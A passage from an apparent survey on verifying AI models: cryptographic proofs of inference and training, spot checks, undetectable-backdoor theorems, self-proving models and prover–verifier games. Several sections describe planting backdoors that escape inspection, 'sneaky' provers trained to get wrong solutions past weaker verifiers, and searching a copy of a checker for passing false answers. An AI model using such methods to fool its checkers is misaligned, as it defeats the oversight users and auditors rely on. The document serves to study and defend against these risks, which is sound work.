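Inference (running a trained model) ordinarily uses floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1000 again. But if we add the two 0.4s first, the total rounds to 1001. Graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in an order that depends on the software and on how many requests they handle at once, so the same model can compute slightly different values for the same prompt. These differences can change which token the model picks, and therefore the text that follows.

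Most provers avoid this problem by replacing the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. The replacement is a slightly different model. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions in ordinary text. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the whole-number version scored 81.8% and the original 83.2%. For FlashProve, a prover that Anthropic released in November 2026, researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number model's top choices. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the replies matched at every position. A provider that wants to prove its replies therefore has to serve the whole-number model to its customers.

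In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove ordinary floating-point inference without changing how the provider serves the model. The method took 450 seconds of GPU time on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and part of the argument that it hides the weights is unfinished. Theorists are also developing interactive proofs for computations that involve rounding, as in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026).

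### What the fastest provers achieve

In 2024 a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model. The system in Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT* (2025) took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to do the same for GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller. The table compares zkLLM with the two leading systems of late 2026. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg and from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

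| System and model | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama 2 | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | under 0.2 MB | about 4 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5 | 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 398 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Sable, Qwen3 | 30.5 billion, of which each token uses 3.3 billion | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |
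| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.2 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB per request | 17 to 21 s per request |

Each system ran on a single GPU, but the GPUs differed, so the times aren't strictly comparable. The developers also measured their own systems. The progress is still large. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM on Qwen2.5, though some of the speedup comes from newer hardware. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model as FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

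Proving a model's run still takes far longer than the run itself. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a run of Qwen2.5 as its own software takes to perform the run. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times, rising to 94 at the heaviest load that Anthropic tested. Solberg puts the price of one 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. An auditor could easily afford that, but a company that answers millions of prompts a day would find it expensive to prove every answer.

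The proofs also support different claims. By default, FlashProve proves only that one token is the model's top choice after the preceding text. It can check every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words, and a reply that the provider has cut short still passes as a complete one. A Sable proof covers every token, the rule for when to stop, and sampling from a random seed the provider didn't choose. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, but each Sable proof reveals a little about them, and after about 19,000 proofs anyone could reconstruct them.

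A bug in any verifier could undermine its guarantee. FlashProve's developers used Lean to prove its protocol sound and to write a slow verifier, but customers would normally use a fast one written in C++. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

An auditor can demand proofs for a sample of replies instead of all of them. Suppose the provider commits to each reply as it sends it, and the auditor later picks one in 1,000 at random. If proving a reply takes 50 times as much computing as producing it, the proofs add only 5% to the provider's computing costs. If the provider used the wrong model for one reply in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 proofs for a 95% chance of catching it. Those proofs would cost less than $200 at Solberg's price. But the audit would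 almost certainly miss a single wrong reply to one important customer.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, sample within a single run instead:

1. The provider commits to every activation in the run.
2. The client picks a random output of the network. The provider reveals its value and the values that feed into it, and the client recomputes it with the committed weights.
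3. The client picks one of those incoming values at random and checks it in the same way, continuing back to the input.

The client follows a whole path because checking isolated activations was a poor way to detect that the provider had used another model. The errors appeared mostly in the late layers, so a random check of an early layer usually passed. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit and the client took about 12 milliseconds to check, compared with 388 seconds and 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The proof was larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 megabytes.

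The guarantee is weaker because it applies only when the provider substitutes a model that behaves substantially differently, so it doesn't cover a copy that differs only on a few rare inputs. It relies on substantially different models leaving different traces, which Anchuri and colleagues confirmed by experiment. They also tried several ways to forge a trace, and none worked, but nobody has proved that every forgery would fail.

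Other methods require someone with the weights to rerun the model. In *TOPLOC*, the provider sends compact hashes of its activations, which tolerate small rounding differences. In its own tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, without false alarms. *DiFR* (2025) compares the provider's tokens with those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed. With at most 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model almost perfectly from a version compressed to four bits per weight. Both methods allow some deviation, so a provider could hide small changes within the tolerance.

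A client can also do part of the work itself. For a fixed n × n weight matrix W, the client picks a secret random row r and computes s = rW once. Whenever the provider claims that Wx = y, the client compares r·y with s·x, which takes 2n multiplications instead of n². With n = 5,120, that is about 10,000 instead of 26 million. This version of Freivalds' check doesn't cover the non-linear steps. *Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to the Llama model of that name, describes a system in which the client checks the matrix–vector products it delegates and the provider does nothing beyond ordinary inference.

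Refereed delegation, described earlier, can settle a dispute between two providers that both run the model, if at least one is honest and their arithmetic matches exactly. In a network with 64 layers, six questions identify the layer where they first disagree. Finding a disputed entry in that layer's table of 4,096 × 5,120 activations takes another 25, and finding the disputed step in the sum of 5,120 products behind it takes 13 more. After about 44 questions, the client only has to check one multiplication and one addition. Anchuri and colleagues include a protocol of this kind, in which the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size. The second run doubles the computation needed for inference, which is far less than multiplying it by 50. But both providers need the weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret can't use an independent competitor as the second provider.

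### Proving a training run

A proof of inference takes the weights as given. A regulator may also want to know how a company produced them, for example whether it trained the model only on permitted data. A training run is a long computation. Each step runs the model on some examples, computes how to change every weight to reduce the errors, and adjusts the weights slightly.

In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and lists the data it used in between. The verifier picks some of these intervals, repeats the training, and checks that the result is within a set distance of the next saved weights. It can't demand an exact match because of floating-point rounding.

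This tolerance helps a forger. Suppose someone steals a finished model whose weights lie at a distance of 100 from a random starting point, and the verifier tolerates a distance of 0.1. The thief can invent a little over 1,000 saved sets of weights along a straight line from the starting point to the finished weights, each less than 0.1 from the next, and claim to have trained with extremely small steps. When the verifier repeats an interval, the weights hardly move, so they end up within 0.1 of the next set. A verifier could refuse such small steps, but other forgeries are harder to exclude. In 2022 Rui Zhang and colleagues forged proofs with much less computation than training takes by making tiny changes to the training data. The next year Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, published forgeries that took even less computation and worked against many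 versions of the check. They concluded that nobody could make proof-of-learning provably secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

Also in 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed checks on the training data. The trainer must commit in advance to the random seed that determines the order of the data. A model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen, so if a saved model does no better on the examples it supposedly just processed than on fresh ones, the trainer probably didn't use them. In their experiments, these checks caught all the known attacks on proof-of-learning. The checks are worse at detecting a small amount of extra data that the trainer doesn't report, because the verifier can test the model only on examples it knows about.

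Succinct arguments avoid the tolerance by proving every step exactly. The best-known example for neural networks is Kaizen, which Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024. It proves each training step in turn and combines the proofs, like the incremental proofs described earlier, so the final proof is 1.63 megabytes however long the training lasts. But each step takes about 15 minutes to prove for VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters. With 16 images per step, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard small dataset, would take about a month to prove.

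| Method | Test case | Reported cost | What acceptance supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (2021) | Image classifiers on small datasets | The verifier repeats part of the training | Little, since forgeries exist |
| Checks on training data (2023) | GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | The verifier tests saved models and repeats some training | The trainer used the listed data, if no unknown attack works |
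| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 262,144 records | Minutes of proving time | The trainer's weights result from the stated algorithm and data |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11, with 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per training step | The same, for a neural network |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues (2024) | An image classifier on CIFAR-10 | About 100 hours | The training followed stated rules for protecting privacy |

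No published proof comes close to covering the training of a large language model. Even if the overhead fell to 50 times the original computation, as it has for inference, proving a three-month training run would take the same hardware more than 12 years. Such a proof would also reveal the training procedure, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, and companies often keep that secret.

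*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving something about the finished model instead. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses test texts, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. The trainer then proves how well the model predicts those texts. Proving the main operations takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, though the parts were measured separately. The proving time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, but the proof establishes nothing about the training data or the algorithm.

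### Proving that a model is close to the best

A buyer can't learn from a test score whether somebody could have trained a better model. Shafer's slides *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (2026) give the example of a seller who asks $1,000,000 for a model that is right on 80% of the buyer's test examples. If the best possible model of the same kind would score 81%, the seller has done well, but if it would score 95%, the buyer should refuse.

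In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced interactive proofs for this question. The class of allowed models, H, is fixed. The prover and the verifier can both draw random labelled examples from the same source. The verifier then either rejects or outputs a model h. Let L(h) be the error rate of h, Opt the lowest error rate of any model in H, and ε and δ small numbers that the verifier chooses.

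- **Completeness:** with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a model with L(h) ≤ Opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** with any prover, the verifier either rejects or outputs such a model, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The prover can train the model in any way, or steal it, because the conditions concern only the result.

If the buyer knows that some model in H makes no errors, testing the seller's model is enough. A model that is wrong more than 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests. Without that knowledge, the buyer has to find out how low an error rate a model in H can achieve, and the obvious way is to train one. The protocol is useful only if it takes less data than training does.

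For some classes of models, verifying takes far fewer examples than learning without help. Learning without help takes about d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Shafer and Saachi Mutreja showed in 2023 that for certain classes a verifier needs only about √d/ε^2.5. With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 1%, and ignoring constant factors, the verifier needs 100 million examples instead of 10 billion.

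The verifier needs fewer examples because it uses a test that resembles the birthday paradox. The prover sends a simplified description of the data, and the verifier checks whether its own examples fit that description. If there are a million equally likely kinds of example, the first repeat typically appears after about 1,200 draws, and repeats come sooner if the true data are less varied than the prover claims. The verifier can therefore test the description without seeing every kind of example. If the description passes, the verifier can use it to work out how well the best model would do.

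Mutreja and Shafer also proved that verification needs at least about √d/ε² examples for every class, so the saving can't be much larger. Goldwasser and her co-authors had already found a class for which verification takes almost as many examples as learning. Nobody has shown a comparable saving for large neural networks.

Even where such a proof exists, it covers only average accuracy on a particular source of examples, so a model can be nearly the best in its class and still give a disastrous answer to one question in a billion.

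### Backdoors that nobody can find

Even if a provider proves that every reply comes from the committed weights and that these weights are as accurate as any in their class, the weights may still contain a backdoor. Every proof of inference would then be sound, including the one for the reply that the backdoor triggers. This is the specification gap again, since the customer wanted a model without hidden behaviour and the provider proved only the source of the replies and the accuracy of the weights.

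In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that the customer can't always find a backdoor by inspecting the model. Their first theorem assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. A malicious trainer can then add a backdoor to any classifier that no efficient test based on querying the model can detect. Someone who knows a secret key can change the classifier's answer on any input by slightly changing the input. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm that queries both the original and the backdoored version can find even one input on which they differ, except with negligible probability.

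Their second theorem covers a customer who can read all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a way of training simple models, and assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Much of modern cryptography also assumes this. If so, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. They proved a similar result for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, under a different hardness assumption. In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to deeper networks, but their result needs a stronger assumption and a network in a deliberately scrambled form. None of these theorems shows that ordinary language models contain such backdoors, or that the backdoors people have planted in them so far are impossible to find.

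In the second theorem, the trainer plants the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore not rule out the backdoor if the trainer could choose those numbers. A proof of training could rule it out by requiring random numbers from a source the trainer doesn't control. Somebody would still have to examine the training data, because the proof would not rule out a backdoor that comes from the data.

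A customer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. In 2024 Goldwasser, Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the correct answer to a number x is 3x, modulo 97, and the model is right on 99% of all inputs. To get the answer for x = 5, the customer picks a random number, say 40, and asks the model about 45 (5 + 40) and 40 instead. The correct answers are 38 and 23, and the difference is 15, which is 3 × 5. Each question on its own is a completely random number, so whoever chose x can't use it to trigger the backdoor. Both answers are right with probability at least 98%, even if the model always gives the wrong answer for 5.

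This defence requires the correct answers, rather than the model, to have a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of it work when the answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, or when a few wave-like patterns dominate them. Nobody knows of such a structure in the correct replies to ordinary prompts.

Another approach is to watch for the trigger while the model is in use. Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu studied this in 2024, assuming that the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from examples. They also proved, under a strong cryptographic assumption, that none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

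## Can a model be trained to give answers that a weaker checker can verify?

A provider can prove that an answer came from a particular network even when the answer is wrong. Customers would often rather have a proof that the answer is right, and researchers have tried to train models to supply one. How far such a proof can be trusted depends on the checker. An ordinary program that has been proved sound rejects false answers from any model, but if the checker is itself a trained model, researchers can only measure how often it makes mistakes.

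### Proving answers to a fixed program

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 8051 and 7553 the answer is 83, and the proof is the pair of multipliers 16 and −15. The verifier confirms that 83 divides both numbers and that

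16 × 7553 − 15 × 8051 = 83.

Any number that divides both 7553 and 8051 also divides the combination of them that equals 83, so it can't be larger than 83. Bézout's identity guarantees that integer multipliers producing the greatest common divisor always exist. A prover that claimed the answer was 1 would fail, because every integer combination of the two numbers is a multiple of 83. The soundness error is therefore zero.

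The model was tiny by current standards, with 6.3 million parameters, and worked with numbers up to 10,000. Amit and her co-authors trained it in several ways, including transcript learning, in which the model imitates records of successful proofs. If the protocol is doubly efficient, the honest prover can produce these records. Otherwise, researchers may be able to work backwards, for example by multiplying two primes to get a number whose factors are already known. But the model may learn the habits of whoever constructed the examples and fail on other questions.

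Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback does not itself require transcripts. The model attempts an answer and a proof, the verifier checks them, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. This cannot improve a model whose attempts are never accepted, so the experiments started with a model that had already learned from transcripts.

The most successful method added intermediate steps to the transcripts. Euclid's algorithm divides 8051 by 7553, leaving 498, then 7553 by 498, leaving 83, then 498 by 83, leaving 0. An extended version also tracks the multipliers. The model saw the first few of these steps in training, but the verifier still checked only the final proof.

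| Training method | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove the answer was much harder than learning to give it. Training with verifier feedback also took four million steps, compared with 100,000 for the other methods. The paper gives the success rate before this training as 40%, 48% and 60% in different places, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

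The verifier's soundness covers every pair of numbers and every prover, so someone who relies on it will never accept a wrong answer. The model's 96% success rate is an average over pairs drawn in the same way as the training examples, where a number between 10 and 100 was about as likely as one between 1,000 and 10,000. Someone who mostly asks about large numbers may get a valid proof less often, and the model may never find one for some pairs. The paper's later title, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025), refers to this contrast.

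A rejection is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. After plain transcript learning, the model failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, but about 97% of those answers were correct.

Finding common divisors doesn't require a neural network, since Euclid's algorithm does it in a few divisions. For harder problems, someone first has to design a sound verifier, and so far each skill has needed its own model. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning eventually succeeds, but only under mathematical assumptions that neural networks generally don't satisfy.

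Researchers have widely applied verifier feedback to large language models, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In much of that work, the checker compares the model's answer with a known one. This is useful in training but doesn't help a user check the answer to a new question. If the checker has a loophole, training also rewards the model for exploiting it.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

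A model's explanation in ordinary language has no fixed program to check it. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed prover–verifier games, in which the verifier is also a neural network and learns to judge the prover's messages. They looked for strategies that neither side could improve on when the verifier commits first and the prover then makes its best reply. The order matters because a sound verifier must not be fooled by a prover that has adapted to it. Their experiments used only small models and simple problems.

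Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the idea at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. People took longer to judge them and made more mistakes.

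They then trained a large prover together with a much smaller verifier. The correct answers were known in advance. Each round had two stages:

1. A new verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that do.

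The sneaky solutions became subtler over time. In one from a late round, two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution's only error is calculating 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and at $50 a gallon, each flatmate pays $100 instead of $75.

To test whether people also benefited, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax and suggest that developers might avoid it by letting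 one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the solution.

In a pilot study with ten contractors, people also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, the prover learned to write nonsense, such as answering "385 dollars" when asked for the age of a girl's father. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes.

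### Letting the verifier ask questions

In Anil's game the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, pointed out that this limits even ideal players to claims in NP. They let the verifier question either one prover over several rounds, which raises the limit to PSPACE, or two provers that can't communicate, which raises it to NEXP, as in the classical protocols. They proved that a valid protocol corresponds to a stable outcome of a game in which the verifier moves first and tries to minimise its error on the worst possible input. But in their experiments they trained the verifier to reduce its average error over a set of examples, as most machine learning does.

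In the first experiment, small networks were trained to decide whether two graphs with about ten points each were isomorphic. The verifier's design prevented it from solving every case alone. When it could question one prover, it learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, but the other protocols brought no improvement. The task suits questioning because the verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other.

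The harder task was to decide whether a Python program did what its description asked. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a bug into half the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and both were trained for eight rounds. Questioning one or two provers improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. Part of that gain may reflect a poor baseline. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method to stop the lone verifier from rejecting too many programs, its accuracy rose substantially, while that of the interactive protocols changed little.

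Hammond and Adam-Day warn that their methods don't guarantee safety. They also note that this kind of training teaches a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, a skill it might later use on people.

### Deliberation without training

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, May 2026) tested whether a similar conversation helps when neither model has trained for it. One model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. A second model accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim, for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer with high confidence only if the second model accepts it and the first model never changed it.

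The table gives results for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the two sets of difficult questions mentioned earlier.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Answers accepted unchanged | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
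| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

In the third row, the accepted answers were less accurate than the others. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't assess. With a stronger pair of models, the accepted answers were again more accurate overall, but not in engineering, where 31% of them were right, against 56% of the rest. The engineering category had only 25 questions.

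A simpler method did better on GPQA Diamond. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept only unanimous answers, which covered 72% of the questions and were 91.5% accurate. The advantage of deliberation with Haiku was that it used about three model calls per question instead of eight. They also assume that the prover defends the answer it considers best, and they say that a strategic prover could defeat the protocol.

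### Why a measured error rate is not a soundness bound

A learned verifier that rejects 1,000 wrong solutions in a row from the provers used in its training probably accepts few wrong solutions like those, but a new prover may produce different ones. If the verifier accepts one wrong solution in a million, a test with 1,000 would almost certainly not include one that it accepts, but a prover that could try three million on its own copy of the verifier would have a 95% chance of finding one. Reinforcement learning does this search more efficiently.

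The same search doesn't work against a sound verifier. For the greatest common divisor, there are no false proofs to find. In Freivalds' check of a matrix product, the prover must commit to its answer before the verifier tosses its coins, so practising on a copy of the verifier doesn't help.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested their verifiers against provers from outside the original training, which is better evidence than the training results alone. They trained new sneaky provers with three different rewards and recorded how long each took to find a weakness. After the initial round, verifiers with about a hundredth of the prover's computing power withstood all the attacks for up to 8,000 training steps, the limit of the test. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks for most of the five rounds. The researchers call these tests "far from complete". The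 results give a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes, but a different kind of attack might succeed much sooner.

A learned verifier can also get good results for the wrong reason. Under one reward scheme that Kirchner and colleagues tried, the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different writing styles. A very small network could tell them apart, and the researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. Such a verifier would accept a wrong solution written in the helpful prover's style.

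### When measured reliability may be enough

People rely on medical tests without a proof of soundness, and a measured error rate may be enough for an AI model too if mistakes cost little. The GPT-5.4 pair's accepted answers on GPQA Diamond were wrong 2.4% of the time (2 of 85). If a human review costs $1 per answer, skipping it saves money as long as a wrong answer costs less than about $42. With so small a sample, however, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%, which would lower that limit to about $12. The calculation also assumes that future questions resemble those in the test and that nobody gains from getting a wrong answer accepted.

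Repeating a check may make errors rarer, but only if the checks fail independently. Imagine three verifiers that each accept 10% of wrong solutions.

| Why the verifier makes mistakes | Wrong solutions that pass one check | Wrong solutions that pass three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong solution has a fresh 10% chance of passing each time | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5% of wrong solutions always pass, and the rest have about a 5.3% chance each time | 10% | 5% |
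| The same 10% of wrong solutions pass every time | 10% | 10% |

A test that checks each solution once can't distinguish these cases. In the coding experiment, Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test example ten times and counted the examples that the verifier got wrong every time. If its mistakes were independent, even a verifier that was wrong 40% of the time would get only about one example in 10,000 wrong all ten times. Hammond and Adam-Day found enough of these examples to use them to compare the protocols, so the verifier must have repeated many of its mistakes.

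Two different methods may have more independent errors than two runs of the same one. In the GPQA Diamond experiment, Sonnet's votes were unanimous but wrong on 12 of the 198 questions. A stricter version of deliberation, in which the verifier must make at least one challenge, accepted an answer to four of those 12, or 33%. Across all 33 questions that Sonnet's majority vote got wrong, the stricter version accepted an answer to about ten, or 30%. We would expect similar rates if the two methods failed independently, but 12 questions are too few to establish that they do. Both methods rely on Sonnet, so a wrong answer that Sonnet gives consistently and defends well could pass both.

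Even fully independent checks protect mainly against accidental errors. If two such checks each accept 1% of wrong answers, only one wrong answer in 10,000 passes both. But a prover with copies of both checks can search for a wrong answer that passes, and if the checks use no fresh randomness, it can use that answer every time.
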